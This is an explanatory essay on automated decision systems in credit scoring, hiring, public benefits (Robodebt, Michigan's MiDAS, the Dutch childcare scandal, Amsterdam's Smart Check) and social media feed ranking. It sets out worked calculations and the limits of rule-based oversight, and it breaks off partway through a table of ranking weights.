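# Automated decisions in lending, hiring, recommendation and public benefits, and the limits of overseeing them by rules

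## How automated decisions are made in lending and hiring

An automated decision is one that a computer system makes, or largely determines, about a person or an item by applying a fixed procedure to data. Banks use such systems to grant or refuse loans, and employers use them to choose which applicants to interview. Online platforms use them to rank what each user sees, and public agencies use them to determine who qualifies for a benefit. Legislatures and regulators have responded with requirements, mostly fixed rules about what data a system may use, what results it may produce and what explanations its operator owes the people it turns down.

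The systems reach a large part of the population. SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, holds data on about 68 million people, nearly every adult in the country, according to *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), a report by vzbv, the national federation of consumer organisations. Opening a current account or signing a mobile phone contract regularly sets off a credit check. In the United States, *Auditing the Audits* (2025), by Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, cites an industry count that found more than 98 per cent of Fortune 500 companies use software to track job applicants. The share that automates selection may be lower, since tracking software may only file applications for a human to read.

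In lending, statistical procedures replaced the judgment of individual loan officers, which people had good reason to complain about. When Americans began to rely on consumer credit in the 1950s and 1960s, loan officers decided who was creditworthy, and some lenders required a single woman to bring a male co-signer for a mortgage, according to *Equalizing Credit Opportunity in Algorithms* (Kumar, Hines and Dickerson, 2022). Numerical scoring existed at the time, but few lenders used it systematically. In 1974 Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which forbids lenders to discriminate by race, sex, marital status and several other traits.

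The textbook chapter *When is automated decision making legitimate?* argues that an automated system is better compared with a bureaucracy than with the loan officer it replaced. Banks, employers and universities rarely left decisions about applicants to one person's discretion. They had written criteria, several people with set roles, and some way for an applicant to point out a mistake. Software that replaces this whole process can remove those safeguards, and much of the law in this field is meant to restore them.

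### The parts of a decision

An automated loan decision starts with data from the application form, the applicant's credit bureau file and the records of earlier borrowers. The lender's analysts choose an outcome to predict, called the target, which is some definition of default. A model, meaning a formula whose numbers come from the earlier records, turns the applicant's data into a score that reflects how likely default is. The lender sets a cut-off score and chooses an action for each side of it, such as approving or refusing the loan, charging a higher interest rate, offering a smaller loan or referring the application to a member of staff.

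The outcome a credit model is trained to predict depends on how its developers define a bad loan. *Cubic Ridge Regression for Scaling Machine Learning Credit Risk Scores* (Sinay, Jiang and Jennings, 2025) defines a loan as good if it is at least 18 months old and has never been more than 30 days late, and as bad if it fell 60 days behind within the first 18 months or was ever written off. A loan that once ran 45 days late and was then brought up to date is neither. *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?* (Poretschkin and Naeven, 2026) uses a public data set in which default means more than 90 days late. The same borrower, paying 70 days late within the first 18 months, would therefore be classed as bad under the first definition and good under the second.

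Different organisations can control different parts of a system. SCHUFA calculates a score, while the bank or shop that asked for it sets the cut-off and acts. Not every system has all the parts. A rule that refuses anyone under 18 uses data to decide on an action without a target or a score. A video platform that ranks clips by predicted engagement has a target and a score but doesn't need a cut-off, because it only has to put the clips in order.

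### Rules for applicants and rules for systems

The word "rule" has two meanings in this field. A decision rule is the procedure that turns facts about a person into an action, such as "refuse anyone who scores below 559". An oversight rule is a fixed requirement that a law or regulator places on the system or its operator, such as "a lender may not ask about an applicant's race". A bank can follow its own decision rule exactly and still break the law. It can also satisfy every oversight rule with a decision rule that predicts nothing, because, as *When is automated decision making legitimate?* points out, private companies are often free to decide badly. The chapter contrasts them with governments, which often must show a rational basis for what they do.

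Oversight can also use standards, which are looser than rules. A rule's content is fixed before any case arises, as with a speed limit of 100 kilometres an hour. A standard states a general aim, such as driving with reasonable care, and a court or an inspector decides what that aim requires in each case. American lending law contains both. The ban on asking about race is a rule. A lender whose policy falls harder on one group may argue that the policy serves a legitimate business necessity, and this defence is a standard because what counts as necessity depends on the case. Rules are easy to check, and a firm can know in advance whether it complies. Standards can cover conduct that nobody foresaw, but they leave the firm to guess whether it complies. Some requirements have features of both. The US federal agencies that enforce the law against job discrimination generally treat it as evidence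 of harm when one group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate. This threshold resembles a rule, but the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission calls it a rule of thumb.

### Where decision rules come from

Some decision rules come from a statute or a written policy. People settle the criteria, a programmer translates them into code, and the computer applies them. For example, an employer's software might automatically reject applicants without a required licence. Other rules rest on expert judgement, such as a credit manager's sense that a borrower with four recent late payments is a greater risk than one with none.

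Decision rules can also be learned from data, and the kind of data matters. A model trained on past outcomes identifies factors associated with repayment among earlier borrowers, while one trained on past human decisions identifies factors associated with approval from earlier decision-makers. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* gives the example of essay-grading software that learns to reproduce teachers' marks. The software may give similar marks for reasons no teacher would accept, such as rewarding sophisticated vocabulary, which good essays tend to contain, without checking whether the argument holds together.

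Almost every system also depends on a business objective, which the data cannot supply. This is what the organisation wants from the decision, such as profit per loan, a vacancy filled by March or lower costs. The chapter discusses a well-known case in American health care, in which a hospital system used an algorithm to pick patients for extra care. The developers had chosen future costs as the target. Black patients tended to cost less than other patients who were just as ill, so the algorithm underestimated how much they would benefit. The choice of target is usually described as a mistake, because cost is a poor proxy for medical need. The chapter raises the possibility that holding down costs was the real goal and the target matched it well. Inspecting the model cannot show which explanation is correct.

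Rules are generally harder to identify and dispute in a model than in a written policy, which has a date, a department and wording that people can argue with. Past human choices are the hardest source of rules to spot in a finished model, because they enter as labels in a data set, where "hired" or "graded B" looks like a plain fact. Expert judgement is also hard to see because it is applied while preparing the data, and the business objective is built into the target and the cut-off. Statute and policy are the most visible, since programmers usually write them as separate conditions outside the model.

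However, building a model requires someone to state a target, which can make explicit a choice that a committee would have left vague. Hand-written rules don't guarantee clear reasons either. The chapter cites research on American housing authorities that ranked veterans above households burdened by very high rents and seldom recorded why. This argument seems right, but stating a target makes the choice explicit to the developers, and whether an applicant or a regulator ever sees it depends on disclosure rules.

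Automation addresses the old complaint that decisions are inconsistent, because software applies the same criteria to everyone, every time. But it cannot supply a good reason for those criteria. In the chapter's example, a coach who picks runners by the colour of their shoes may be perfectly consistent but is still arbitrary.

### A credit scorecard, worked through

The scorecard is the classic form of automated lending, and Poretschkin and Naeven describe it as still widely used for consumer credit. It is a table in which each fact about the applicant adds or subtracts points, and the total is the score.

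To build a credit scorecard, analysts first choose the outcome to predict and a time window, such as falling 90 days late within two years. They then clean the data and narrow a list of candidate variables that may run to hundreds. They drop some because they predict little and others because regulation or the lender's own judgement rules them out. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) notes that race and gender are usually removed at this stage. The analysts then divide each remaining variable into bands. By convention, every band holds at least 5 per cent of the records, and risk must move in one direction from band to band, so that a higher income never lowers an applicant's score.

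Each band next gets a number called its weight of evidence:

weight of evidence = ln (share of all good borrowers who fall in the band ÷ share of all bad borrowers who fall in it)

Poretschkin and Naeven's example uses the records of 105,000 borrowers, of whom 7,018 defaulted. In the lowest income band, up to 2,692 a month, there were 14,047 people and 1,236 defaults. The band therefore holds 13.1 per cent of the good borrowers and 17.6 per cent of the bad ones, and the logarithm of 13.1/17.6 is −0.30. For incomes of 9,900 and above the figure is +0.45. A logistic regression, a standard method for estimating the chance of a yes-or-no outcome, then works out how much weight each variable should carry next to the others, and the analysts convert the result into points. These are two of the variables in a scorecard that Poretschkin and Naeven built largely by hand:

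| Fact about the borrower | Points |
|---|---|
| Monthly income up to 3,000 | −3 |
| Monthly income over 3,000, up to 5,000 | −2 |
| Monthly income over 5,000, up to 7,000 | 0 |
| Monthly income over 7,000, up to 10,000 | 2 |
| Monthly income over 10,000 | 5 |
| Income missing from the file | 2 |
| No payment 30 to 59 days late in the past two years | 8 |
| One such late payment | −14 |
| Two or more | −29 |

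Someone whose income is missing from the file is rated as highly as someone who earns 8,000 a month. This odd rule came from the records, in which people with no stated income defaulted less often than average.

People also decided much else in the table. Poretschkin and Naeven left out age and number of dependants on ethical grounds, and set the direction in which each variable could affect the score. For a companion scorecard, an algorithm drew the bands and picked the variables. The two scorecards performed almost identically. Given one good and one bad borrower chosen at random, each ranked the pair correctly about 85 per cent of the time. So a lender can move much of the work from experts to an algorithm, or back, with little change in measured accuracy.

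What do the points mean? Lenders usually fix the scale by the odds, the number of good borrowers for each bad one. Sinay and colleagues give the general equation:

score = base score + (points to double the odds ÷ ln 2) × (ln odds − ln base odds)

Suppose a lender wants 600 points to stand for odds of 50 to 1, and 20 extra points to double the odds. Then 20 ÷ ln 2 is 28.9, and the equation reduces to

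score = 487 + 28.9 × ln (good-to-bad odds)

About 2 per cent of borrowers who score 600 default. At 580, the odds of repayment are 25 to 1, so 3.8 per cent default. The scale is a convention, and a score means little unless the reader knows which scale it uses. Sinay and colleagues centred theirs on 650 points at odds of 4.7 to 1, a default rate of about 17 per cent. On the scale used here, 650 points would mean a default rate well under 1 per cent.

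Nothing so far says whom to lend to. For that the lender needs to know what a loan is worth. Say that a good loan earns 5 for every 100 lent and a bad one loses 60. If p is the chance of default, the lender breaks even when

5 × (1 − p) = 60 × p

which gives p = 5/65, or 7.7 per cent. Those are odds of 12 to 1, and the equation turns them into a cut-off of about 559.

An applicant with a clean record scores 580, and the lender approves the loan because it expects to make 2.50 per 100 lent. With two late payments, the same person would lose 37 points under the table above and score 543. The default risk would rise to about 12.6 per cent, and the lender would refuse the loan because it would expect to lose 3.20 per 100 lent. If the lender then raised its interest rate so that a good loan earned 10 per 100 lent, the break-even odds would fall to 6 to 1 and the cut-off to 539, so the applicant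 with 543 points would get the loan. (This assumes that the higher rate does not itself cause more defaults, which it might.) The rate change reverses the decision without any change in the applicant, the data or the model, because the cut-off comes from the lender's business case and cannot be derived from statistical analysis of borrowers' records.

At the cut-off, twelve applicants in thirteen would repay, so a lender that rejects everyone just below it is rejecting mostly good borrowers. This makes financial sense for the lender, because one default wipes out the profit on twelve sound loans. But the calculation leaves out the harm to the eleven or twelve in every thirteen who would have repaid.

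The reliability of a cut-off also depends on how closely scores match borrowers' actual odds of repaying. Sinay and colleagues converted a machine-learning model's output into scores by the usual straight-line method and found that borrowers near 650 points had odds of 6.6 to 1, instead of the 4.7 to 1 intended by the scale. With a curved fit, the odds near that score were 4.3 to 1, which was closer. A lender using the straight-line scores would have refused people who were safer than their scores implied.

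### The rules around the score

The German credit bureau SCHUFA has published the points behind the new credit score it introduced on 17 March 2026, the date given in BBVA's *The new SCHUFA score*. SCHUFA adds up the points for twelve criteria to produce a score from 100 to 999. A person with no recorded payment default gets 264 points for that criterion. Someone who has just settled a default gets 100, rising to 135 after a year and 152 after two. Time at the current address is worth up to 94 points, with none for the first seven months and the full amount after 20 years. A person with no inquiries or transactions for current accounts and credit cards in the past year gets 117 points, while someone with three or more gets zero.

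SCHUFA justifies the address criterion with its records, in which people who had recently moved ran into payment trouble more often. One person whose complaint vzbv collected asked what a flat has to do with finances. The complainant wanted a reason for the link, but a decision rule drawn from past outcomes provides only the correlation.

If a person has an unpaid default, SCHUFA reports the default to the company that asked and does not calculate a score. This is a policy rule, an if-then condition that applies regardless of what the score would have been. Lenders add their own rules. They may set a minimum age, refuse anyone in insolvency proceedings, or cap the loan at a multiple of income.

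*The Human in the Loop in automated credit lending* (2025), a study by the Berlin research institute HIIG, describes how German banks combine automated scoring with human review. The bank enters a credit bureau's score into its own traffic-light system. Green leads to approval and red to refusal, and front-desk staff have no authority to change either result when the data are clear. A risk analyst reads the yellow files and decides them. One adviser told the researchers about parents on parental leave whose drop in income seemed to rule out a mortgage until a colleague agreed to process the application by hand. In the terms used above, the green and red files fall under a rule and the yellow ones under something closer to a standard.

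HIIG reports that banks still rely mostly on rigid if-then rules in credit checks and that adaptive AI is not yet common. This finding is based on interviews and includes no percentages, and some of the bank employees could not say whether their own systems were rule-based or used AI. Such employees are reliable sources on how files move through a bank but poor sources on the statistics behind the score, and the score that feeds a traffic light may come from any kind of model.

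In 2025 the European Central Bank held workshops with 13 large banks, ten of which used AI for credit scoring. Those ten were about 67 per cent of the large banks reporting such use, according to the ECB's *AI workshops with banks 2025* (2025), implying a total of about 15. The percentage is based on a survey of 110 banks for 2024, described in *AI's impact on banking* (Singh, Schupbach and colleagues, 2025). Even this small total is uncertain, because there is no agreement on whether an ordinary logistic regression counts as AI.

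The 13 banks mostly used models built from decision trees, which sort applicants by a long series of yes-or-no splits, and tended to run them alongside their older tools, at least at first. No bank let a model keep learning once it was in use. None used generative AI for credit scoring, and they gave development time, cost and doubts about trustworthiness as reasons. Staff made the final decision except on small retail loans, which banks automate "sometimes" according to one ECB slide and "often" according to another. This information came from the banks themselves, and Singh and colleagues warn against generalising from so few, though banks that had not reported any AI are unlikely to be more adventurous.

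### A hiring funnel

Hiring works by elimination over several steps, often with a different tool at each. Imagine an employer with five vacancies and 1,000 applications.

The online job application form opens with knock-out questions, such as whether the applicant has a driving licence, a nursing registration or the right to work in the country. A wrong answer ends the application at once. These questions apply hand-written decision rules, with no score or prediction, and can remove hundreds of people before anyone reads their applications. They also leave no room for explanation, so an applicant whose licence arrives next week can only answer yes or no.

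The 700 remaining applicants then go through résumé matching. Software extracts job titles, dates and skills from each résumé and compares them with the vacancy. The simple method counts shared keywords. A more flexible one converts both texts into long lists of numbers, called embeddings, which are close together when the texts have similar meanings, so "accounts payable" can match "bookkeeping" even though they share no words. Both methods measure how closely a résumé resembles the job advertisement, but neither tests whether that resemblance predicts good work.

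The employer then ranks the 700 by score, and a recruiter with time for 60 files opens the top 60. Unlike the lender's cut-off of 559, which is the same however many people apply, the score needed to reach the recruiter depends on the other applicants. An applicant ranked 50th gets read, but if the advertisement had drawn twice as many people of the same quality, the same résumé would have ranked around 100th and gone unread. New York City's law on automated hiring tools, Local Law 144, distinguishes selection tools, which move applicants forward, from scoring tools, which give them a number, as Gerchick and colleagues explain. In practice, when a recruiter opens only the top-ranked files, much of the selection has already happened through scoring.

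The 60 may go on to an assessment, such as a timed test, a personality questionnaire or a recorded interview. The scores can come from an answer key or from a model trained on earlier candidates. Fifteen people reach an interview with a human.

Language models, the systems behind chatbots, can take over several of these steps at once. The employer or its supplier writes an instruction in ordinary language, attaches the job description and a résumé, and asks for a grade or a short summary. Unless someone has trained the model further on the employer's own records, nobody has chosen a target and checked it against outcomes at that firm. Part of the decision rule is in the instruction, which anyone with access can read. The rest is what the model learned from its general training about what a strong candidate looks like, which cannot be looked up in a table of points.

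Each step feeds into the next, so an applicant's result depends on all of them, and checking one tool covers only part of the process. Gerchick and colleagues note that hiring involves human decision-makers and several connected tools, and that some applicants bypass the software through informal channels.

Where an employer does train a model on its own records, the choice of target matters at least as much as it does for a lender. Predicting who was hired and predicting who performed well can rank the same groups of applicants in opposite orders. Suppose that 200 past applicants came from a northern university and 200 from a southern one. Recruiters hired 100 of the northerners and 20 of the southerners, of whom 50 northerners and 15 southerners went on to earn good appraisals. A model that predicts who was hired will favour northern applicants, because 50 per cent of them were hired, compared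 with 10 per cent of southern applicants. A model that predicts who performed well will favour southern applicants, because 75 per cent of the southerners hired earned good appraisals, compared with 50 per cent of the northerners hired.

A model trained on "was hired" copies the recruiters' decisions, including any prejudice they had, and makes the result look like a finding. "Performed well" at least concerns the work, but the 20 southerners had survived a much harsher selection, so their success may not carry over to the next 200 applicants, and the firm never saw how the 180 it turned away would have done. Appraisals are also managers' opinions. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* observes that many attempts to predict an objective outcome turn out to copy human judgement, which may well be true of predicting job performance.

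### The kinds of oversight rule

Lawmakers have attached requirements to nearly every part of this process. They fall into six main kinds.

- Bans on data act at the start: under the American rules that Kumar and colleagues described in 2022, a lender outside the mortgage market may not, with narrow exceptions, ask about an applicant's race, religion, national origin or sex.
- Outcome tests leave the inputs alone and compare how often different groups get the loan or the job.
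- Duties to give reasons apply after the action, as when an American lender must send a refused applicant a statement of the main grounds, called an adverse action notice.
- Human review gives the person a way back in, and European law grants it, along with a right to contest the decision, where an automated score largely determines whether someone gets a contract.
- Audits check a system against a stated requirement at a given date, and Local Law 144 forbids employers to use a covered hiring tool unless it has had a bias audit within the past year.
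- Disclosure puts information in front of outsiders, as when American mortgage lenders must report the race and sex of their applicants, the same facts that other lenders may not ask for.

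## Rules written by hand for public benefits

Public benefits agencies have got simple hand-written rules badly wrong and applied them to hundreds of thousands of people. These cases are a good test of whether opacity, a common complaint about models learned from data, is the only obstacle to oversight. If it were, a short rule that people wrote and then left alone should be easy to oversee. Outsiders could read the rule and compare it with the law, and if it broke the law, someone with the power to stop it would do so. A system that passed its checks would also behave in use as it did in testing.

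### From statute to code

Governments automate more than final decisions. Parliament of Australia's *Automated decision-making*, a chapter by a Senate committee, also counts software that recommends a decision to an official or establishes some of the facts behind it. The problems in Australia and Michigan began with fact-finding, because the software applied a legal test to an income figure that was in effect a guess.

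A statute can let an official judge whether a claimant had a good reason for sending a form late. A programmer has to replace that discretion with a test a computer can run, such as a list of accepted reasons, or send the case to a person. Exceptions are also easy to lose. If the law makes an exception for people whose employers misreported their pay, but no field in the database records misreporting, the software can't apply the exception.

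Software can shift the burden of proof without anyone noticing. The law determines who loses when evidence is missing, and normally whoever claims a debt must prove it. But a programmer also has to specify what the software does when evidence is missing, such as when a reply field is empty. That instruction determines who has to prove what, even though it looks like a technical detail.

### Robodebt: the averaging rule

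Robodebt is the popular name for a scheme the Australian government ran from 2015 to 2019 to recover overpaid benefits. The Department of Human Services had long compared the earnings that recipients declared with those that employers reported to the tax office. Before Robodebt, staff investigated about 20,000 of the most suspicious mismatches a year. They contacted the recipient and, if that did not explain the mismatch, required the employer to supply details. Under Robodebt, the department used the tax office figure itself as the evidence.

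The government set out to examine 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years, according to the Royal Commission's overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). The department wrote to each person and asked for an explanation online. If the person did not reply, or could not explain the difference, the system divided the employer's figure evenly over the fortnights in the period the employer had given, which was often the whole year. If the average exceeded what a recipient could earn before losing benefit, the department claimed an overpayment and could add a 10 per cent penalty. People who logged on and confirmed a correct annual total triggered the same calculation without being warned that they would.

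Take someone who earns 2,000 dollars a fortnight for half a year, loses the job, and claims benefits for the other half with no income. The year's earnings are 13 × 2,000 = 26,000 dollars. Spread over 26 fortnights, they come to 1,000 a fortnight, so the system credits the person with 1,000 dollars in each of the 13 fortnights when there was no pay at all. Suppose, to keep the sums simple, that recipients may earn 150 dollars a fortnight freely and then lose 50 cents of benefit for each further dollar. The invented debt is

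13 × 0.5 × (1,000 − 150) = 5,525 dollars

and the penalty brings it to 6,077.50. The person owes nothing.

A second person who earned 1,000 dollars every fortnight of the year, and declared none of it while claiming benefits for 13 fortnights, would really owe 5,525 dollars. Both people earned 26,000 dollars over the year, so a calculation based only on the annual total can't distinguish them. If the first person's employer had reported the exact dates of the job, the system would have put the 2,000-dollar payments in the right fortnights and found no debt. But employers didn't have to report dates more precisely than the financial year.

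Averaging income was legally defective because Australia's Social Security Act 1991 bases entitlement on what a person actually earned in each fortnight, so that support arrives when money is short. Averaging was acceptable where other evidence, such as the recipient's own confirmation, showed that pay had been steady. An expert report for the Royal Commission, described in Austaxpolicy, found the practice inconsistent with social security policy since the 1980s and especially unsuited to students, whose academic year does not match the tax year. The department's staff had read a provision that allowed averaging in particular circumstances as a general permission.

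The scheme also reversed the burden of proof. Recipients had to document earnings from up to five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for six months. Some of their employers had since closed. A whistle-blower quoted in Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts* alleged that staff were not allowed to check the system's results against evidence that recipients or employers had already supplied.

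### Who read the rule, and what they did

Officials knew about the problem before the scheme began. Late in 2014, lawyers in the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the legislation, advised that debts calculated this way might not be consistent with it. The same year, the Department of Human Services compared averaged debts with debts staff had calculated by hand, and just over 95 per cent differed, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023). That figure doesn't show how large the differences were or in which direction they ran, but it does mean that averaging rarely produced the correct debt.

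The officials responded by removing the word "averaging" from the proposal. The version that reached Cabinet in March 2015 stated that how the department assessed income would not change. In the pilot that followed, about 60 per cent of the 2,600 people never responded, so most debts in the full scheme would be based on averages. A draft brief on these results never went to the head of the department.

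In September 2016 the department expanded from a trial with about 1,000 people to sending 20,000 letters a week. By late January 2017 it had raised averaged debts against 99,404 people, 76 per cent of those who had been through the online system. The department pointed out at the time that about 80 per cent of its letters had led to a debt, and critics called the other 20 per cent its error rate. Neither figure measured how many letters were justified, because a debt produced by the averaging rule was not evidence that the letter had been justified.

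The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, then examined the business rules behind the system, as advocates of transparent rules would recommend. In April 2017 he concluded that they accurately captured the requirements of the law, and ministers cited this against critics for the next two years. Officials had first withheld the 2014 legal advice from him, then dismissed it with a false account of later changes to the scheme. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that one senior official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman and that another had misled colleagues who were preparing the Cabinet submission. It cleared four other people.

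Deception explains much of this, but not all of it. Members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed benefit decisions, saw the defect and set aside individual debts because an average could not prove what anyone had earned. The department corrected those cases, did not appeal, and kept averaging for everyone else. The tribunal did not publish decisions at this level, so other recipients could not rely on them. In August 2018 an outside law firm also concluded in draft advice that the practice was unlawful, but no one acted on it. The rule was readable, and several people with legal training had read it correctly, but it stayed in use because no one with the power to stop it wanted to.

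AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023) traces this unwillingness to politics. The social services minister had promised to be a "strong welfare cop on the beat", the government wanted savings, and a system that treated recipients as likely cheats suited both aims. The article concludes that simple hand-written systems can encode prejudice as well as learned ones can. Robodebt's prejudice was in its default rule, which counted a recipient's silence as an admission.

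Two recipients took the government to the Federal Court in 2019. That November, as part of a settlement with one of them, the court declared that averaged income was not enough for a decision-maker to conclude that a debt existed. The government later refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts of A$1.751 billion. A class action settled in 2020 added A$112 million in compensation, according to TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims*. The claimants returned to court after the Royal Commission uncovered new evidence, and in June 2026 a judge approved a further A$475 million for about 125,000 people, an average of about A$3,800 each, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). The budget package that contained Robodebt had promised savings of A$1.7 billion, but SBS News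 puts the cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. The Royal Commission also knew of several people who had died by suicide after the department raised debts against them.

### MiDAS in Michigan

Michigan's unemployment agency made a similar mistake with the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which decided fraud cases without staff between October 2013 and August 2015. The Sixth Circuit's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023) explains that MiDAS used logic trees, which are branching series of if-then questions. The software recorded fraud if a claimant did not return a questionnaire or gave certain multiple-choice answers. Fraud ordinarily requires an intention to deceive, and an unreturned form is poor evidence of that because it may have gone to an old address.

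Claimants had 30 days to contest a fraud finding, after which the state could seize wages or tax refunds worth up to four times the alleged fraud. Michigan Public (2016) reported that the state auditor found many claimants never received a notice. Claimants who didn't know about a finding couldn't use the rule that allowed them to contest it.

The error rate depends on which cases one counts. The system flagged 53,633 cases, and a state review of some of them found errors in 93 per cent of those it examined, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). The Associated Press (2017) reported that this rate applied to findings the computer had made. Staff had some involvement in about 28,000 other cases. By May 2017 the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency had reviewed 14,454 of these and reversed 6,872, or 47.5 per cent, according to its *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress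 in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017).

Human involvement may have halved the errors, but the cases that reached staff may also have differed from the others to begin with. In 72 per cent of the reversals, roughly 4,950 cases, the agency had averaged a claimant's wages over a whole quarter and concluded that the person had worked in weeks claimed as unemployed. An official applying that rule would make the same mistake as a computer. The US Department of Labor later disallowed the averaging, and the agency reversed such findings unless the employer supplied weekly figures. These reversals therefore mean that the state couldn't prove its case, and some of the claimants may have been overpaid.

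### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Netherlands, the harshest rule was in the law itself, as the courts then read it. Parents received childcare benefit in advance and paid part of the childcare bill themselves. If they could not prove they had paid the full amount, the tax authority reclaimed the entire year's benefit. For example, if the bill was 12,000 euros and the benefit covered 10,000, a parent who could prove paying only 1,500 of the remaining 2,000 would have to repay all 10,000 euros. Under a proportionate rule, the authority would reclaim about 417 euros.

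The Council of State, the highest court for these disputes, upheld the all-or-nothing reading for years and abandoned it only in October 2019. A parliamentary inquiry's December 2020 report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, blamed the legislature and the courts as well as the tax authority, and the government resigned the following month. Until 2019, the authority's rule matched the law as the courts interpreted it, so comparing the two would not have revealed a problem. Such a comparison can identify unlawful rules but not unjust ones that the courts have approved.

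The scandal also involved a learned model that picked out applications for closer checks. In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found that the tax authority had used whether an applicant held Dutch nationality as a risk indicator, and that this was unlawful and discriminatory. The complaint about opacity applies well to this model. But the model only influenced who was scrutinised, and fraud investigators also went after parents simply because they used a suspect childminding agency. Neither the model nor these investigations explain why a gap of 500 euros could cost a family 10,000. The same law would still have ruined families if the model had been perfectly fair, though the families affected would have been more representative.

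### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam knew this history when it built Smart Check, a model to pick out welfare applications that needed investigation. The case challenges the view that better safeguards would have been enough. A 2025 joint investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw described the project. The city trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations and gave it 15 characteristics, such as assets and earlier benefit claims, but left out nationality, gender and age. It chose a type of model that let staff see what each characteristic added to a score, brought in outside experts, and consulted a council of benefit recipients and their advocates, which opposed the project.

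Early tests showed that the model wrongly flagged applicants without Dutch nationality more often than Dutch ones. The developers reweighted the training records, and the gap shrank. In 2023 the city tried the corrected model on about 1,600 real applications over three months. This time the model was more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals and women, and it was no better than caseworkers at choosing whom to investigate. The city ended the project.

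This was partly a success for oversight, because Amsterdam found the problem in a pilot and was willing to stop. Australia also ran a pilot but buried the results. The Dutch trial suggests that a readable system may not behave in use as it did in tests, even after it has been measured and corrected. The correction was fitted to old investigations, and the new applicants were different people. Part of the reversal could be chance, since 1,600 applications leave few wrongly flagged people in each group. Stopping also didn't settle the question of fairness, because it left the choice to caseworkers, and the first, biased version had been trained on data from investigations by city staff.

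### Proving the error in court

Probably the best argument for written rules is that their errors are easier to prove. Nobody needed source code or a statistician to show Robodebt's error, since someone who earned 26,000 dollars in a year may have earned nothing in March. And because one rule had produced all the averaged debts, a single court declaration undermined them all, including those of people who had never complained. A claimant who suspected a learned model of bias would need data about many other applicants, and even Amsterdam had to run a live trial to find out how its own model behaved.

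Five years passed, though, between the first legal advice and the declaration. The debt notices did not explain the calculation, so people had to work out the rule before they could challenge it. When a woman brought the first of the two Federal Court cases, the department recalculated her debt as zero, hoping to end the case without a ruling. In Michigan, the courts approved a settlement of 20 million US dollars for about 3,000 people in January 2024 (Carr, 2024, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*). The state's reviews had covered about 40,000. The State of Michigan acknowledges in *Settlement of civil rights class action alleging false accusations of unemployment fraud* (2022) that a 2019 court decision had reduced the number who could claim.

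The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that agencies make their business rules and algorithms available to independent experts, and that the government consider giving a body the power to audit automated decisions. Carney argues in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* that later reforms protect individual rights better but do little about the structural causes of such schemes. An opinion piece in The New Daily (2026) argues that nothing has changed. It describes newer automated assessments in which a reviewer, even at the tribunal, can only order the system to decide again, which produces the same answer if the facts entered and the rule are the same.

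## How recommendation systems rank, and what the law asks of them

A recommendation system is the software that picks and orders what each user sees on an online platform. It compares thousands of items for one person at one moment, and the company that runs it decides what makes one order better than another. The law fixes what a benefit claimant is owed, which is why a court could rule that Robodebt had got it wrong, but no law fixes the order of posts in a social media feed.

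### From thousands of posts to a few dozen

X, formerly Twitter, was the first very large platform to publish its ranking code in detail, so its main feed, For You, is the best-documented example. Each time a user opens the feed, the system gathers candidate posts. In 2023 it gathered about 1,500, roughly half from accounts the user followed (Li and Gao, 2026, *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*). It found the rest through models of users' interests and connections.

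A second model then predicts how this user would react to each candidate, such as the chance of a like, a reply, a repost or a complaint to the moderators. The system combines these predictions into one number:

score = sum of (weight × predicted probability)

The weight is how much the platform values each reaction. After scoring, the system adjusts some of the scores, removes posts that break the platform's rules, and mixes in advertisements. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, followed one reply through the code that X published in September 2025. The system would have dropped the reply if it was more than 48 hours old or the viewer had already seen it. It then multiplied the reply's score by 0.75 because the viewer did not follow the author, and by 0.75 again because it was a reply, which left about 56 per cent of the original score. Those were default settings, and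 X could use other values in the live system.

Suppose the model gives post A a 20 per cent chance of a like and a 1 per cent chance of a reply, and gives post B 5 per cent and 4 per cent. With a weight of 1 for a like and 2 for a reply, the scores are

A: 1 × 0.20 + 2 × 0.01 = 0.22
B: 1 × 0.05 + 2 × 0.04 = 0.13

and A goes first. If the platform raises the weight of a reply to 15, A scores 0.35 and B scores 0.65, so B goes first. The order flips when a reply is worth exactly five likes, because A's lead in likes (15 percentage points) is five times B's lead in replies (3 points).

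### Where the weights come from

A platform can check its predictions against what users later do, although the ranking influences their behavior. This check doesn't work for the weights, because the company chooses them according to what it wants from its users.

In January 2018 Facebook announced that it would favour "meaningful social interactions", meaning posts that get friends and family talking, over passive viewing. Staff turned this aim into points. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (The Wall Street Journal, 2021) describes internal documents in which a like was worth 1 point, an emoji reaction or a plain reshare 5, and a substantial comment 30. Staff had to choose these values because the word "meaningful" did not determine them. Facebook's own researchers later warned that publishers and political parties were turning to outrage because it drew comments. *Five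 points for anger, one for a 'like'* (The Washington Post, 2021) reports that Facebook cut the value of the angry emoji in stages, from five times that of a like to zero by September 2020.

Twitter published its own ranking weights in 2023, in a file alongside its code. A like counted 0.5, a retweet 1 and a reply 13.5. Bekavac and Mayer note that a reply the post's author then engaged with counted 150 times as much as a like. The former Facebook data scientist who found the file, quoted by NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, thought the scheme was very similar to Facebook's. In August 2026 X published new weights, which lowered the weight of a reply to 5.

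The table applies each set of weights to posts A and B. Scores are comparable only within a row.

| Weights | Like | Reply or comment | Post A | Post B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
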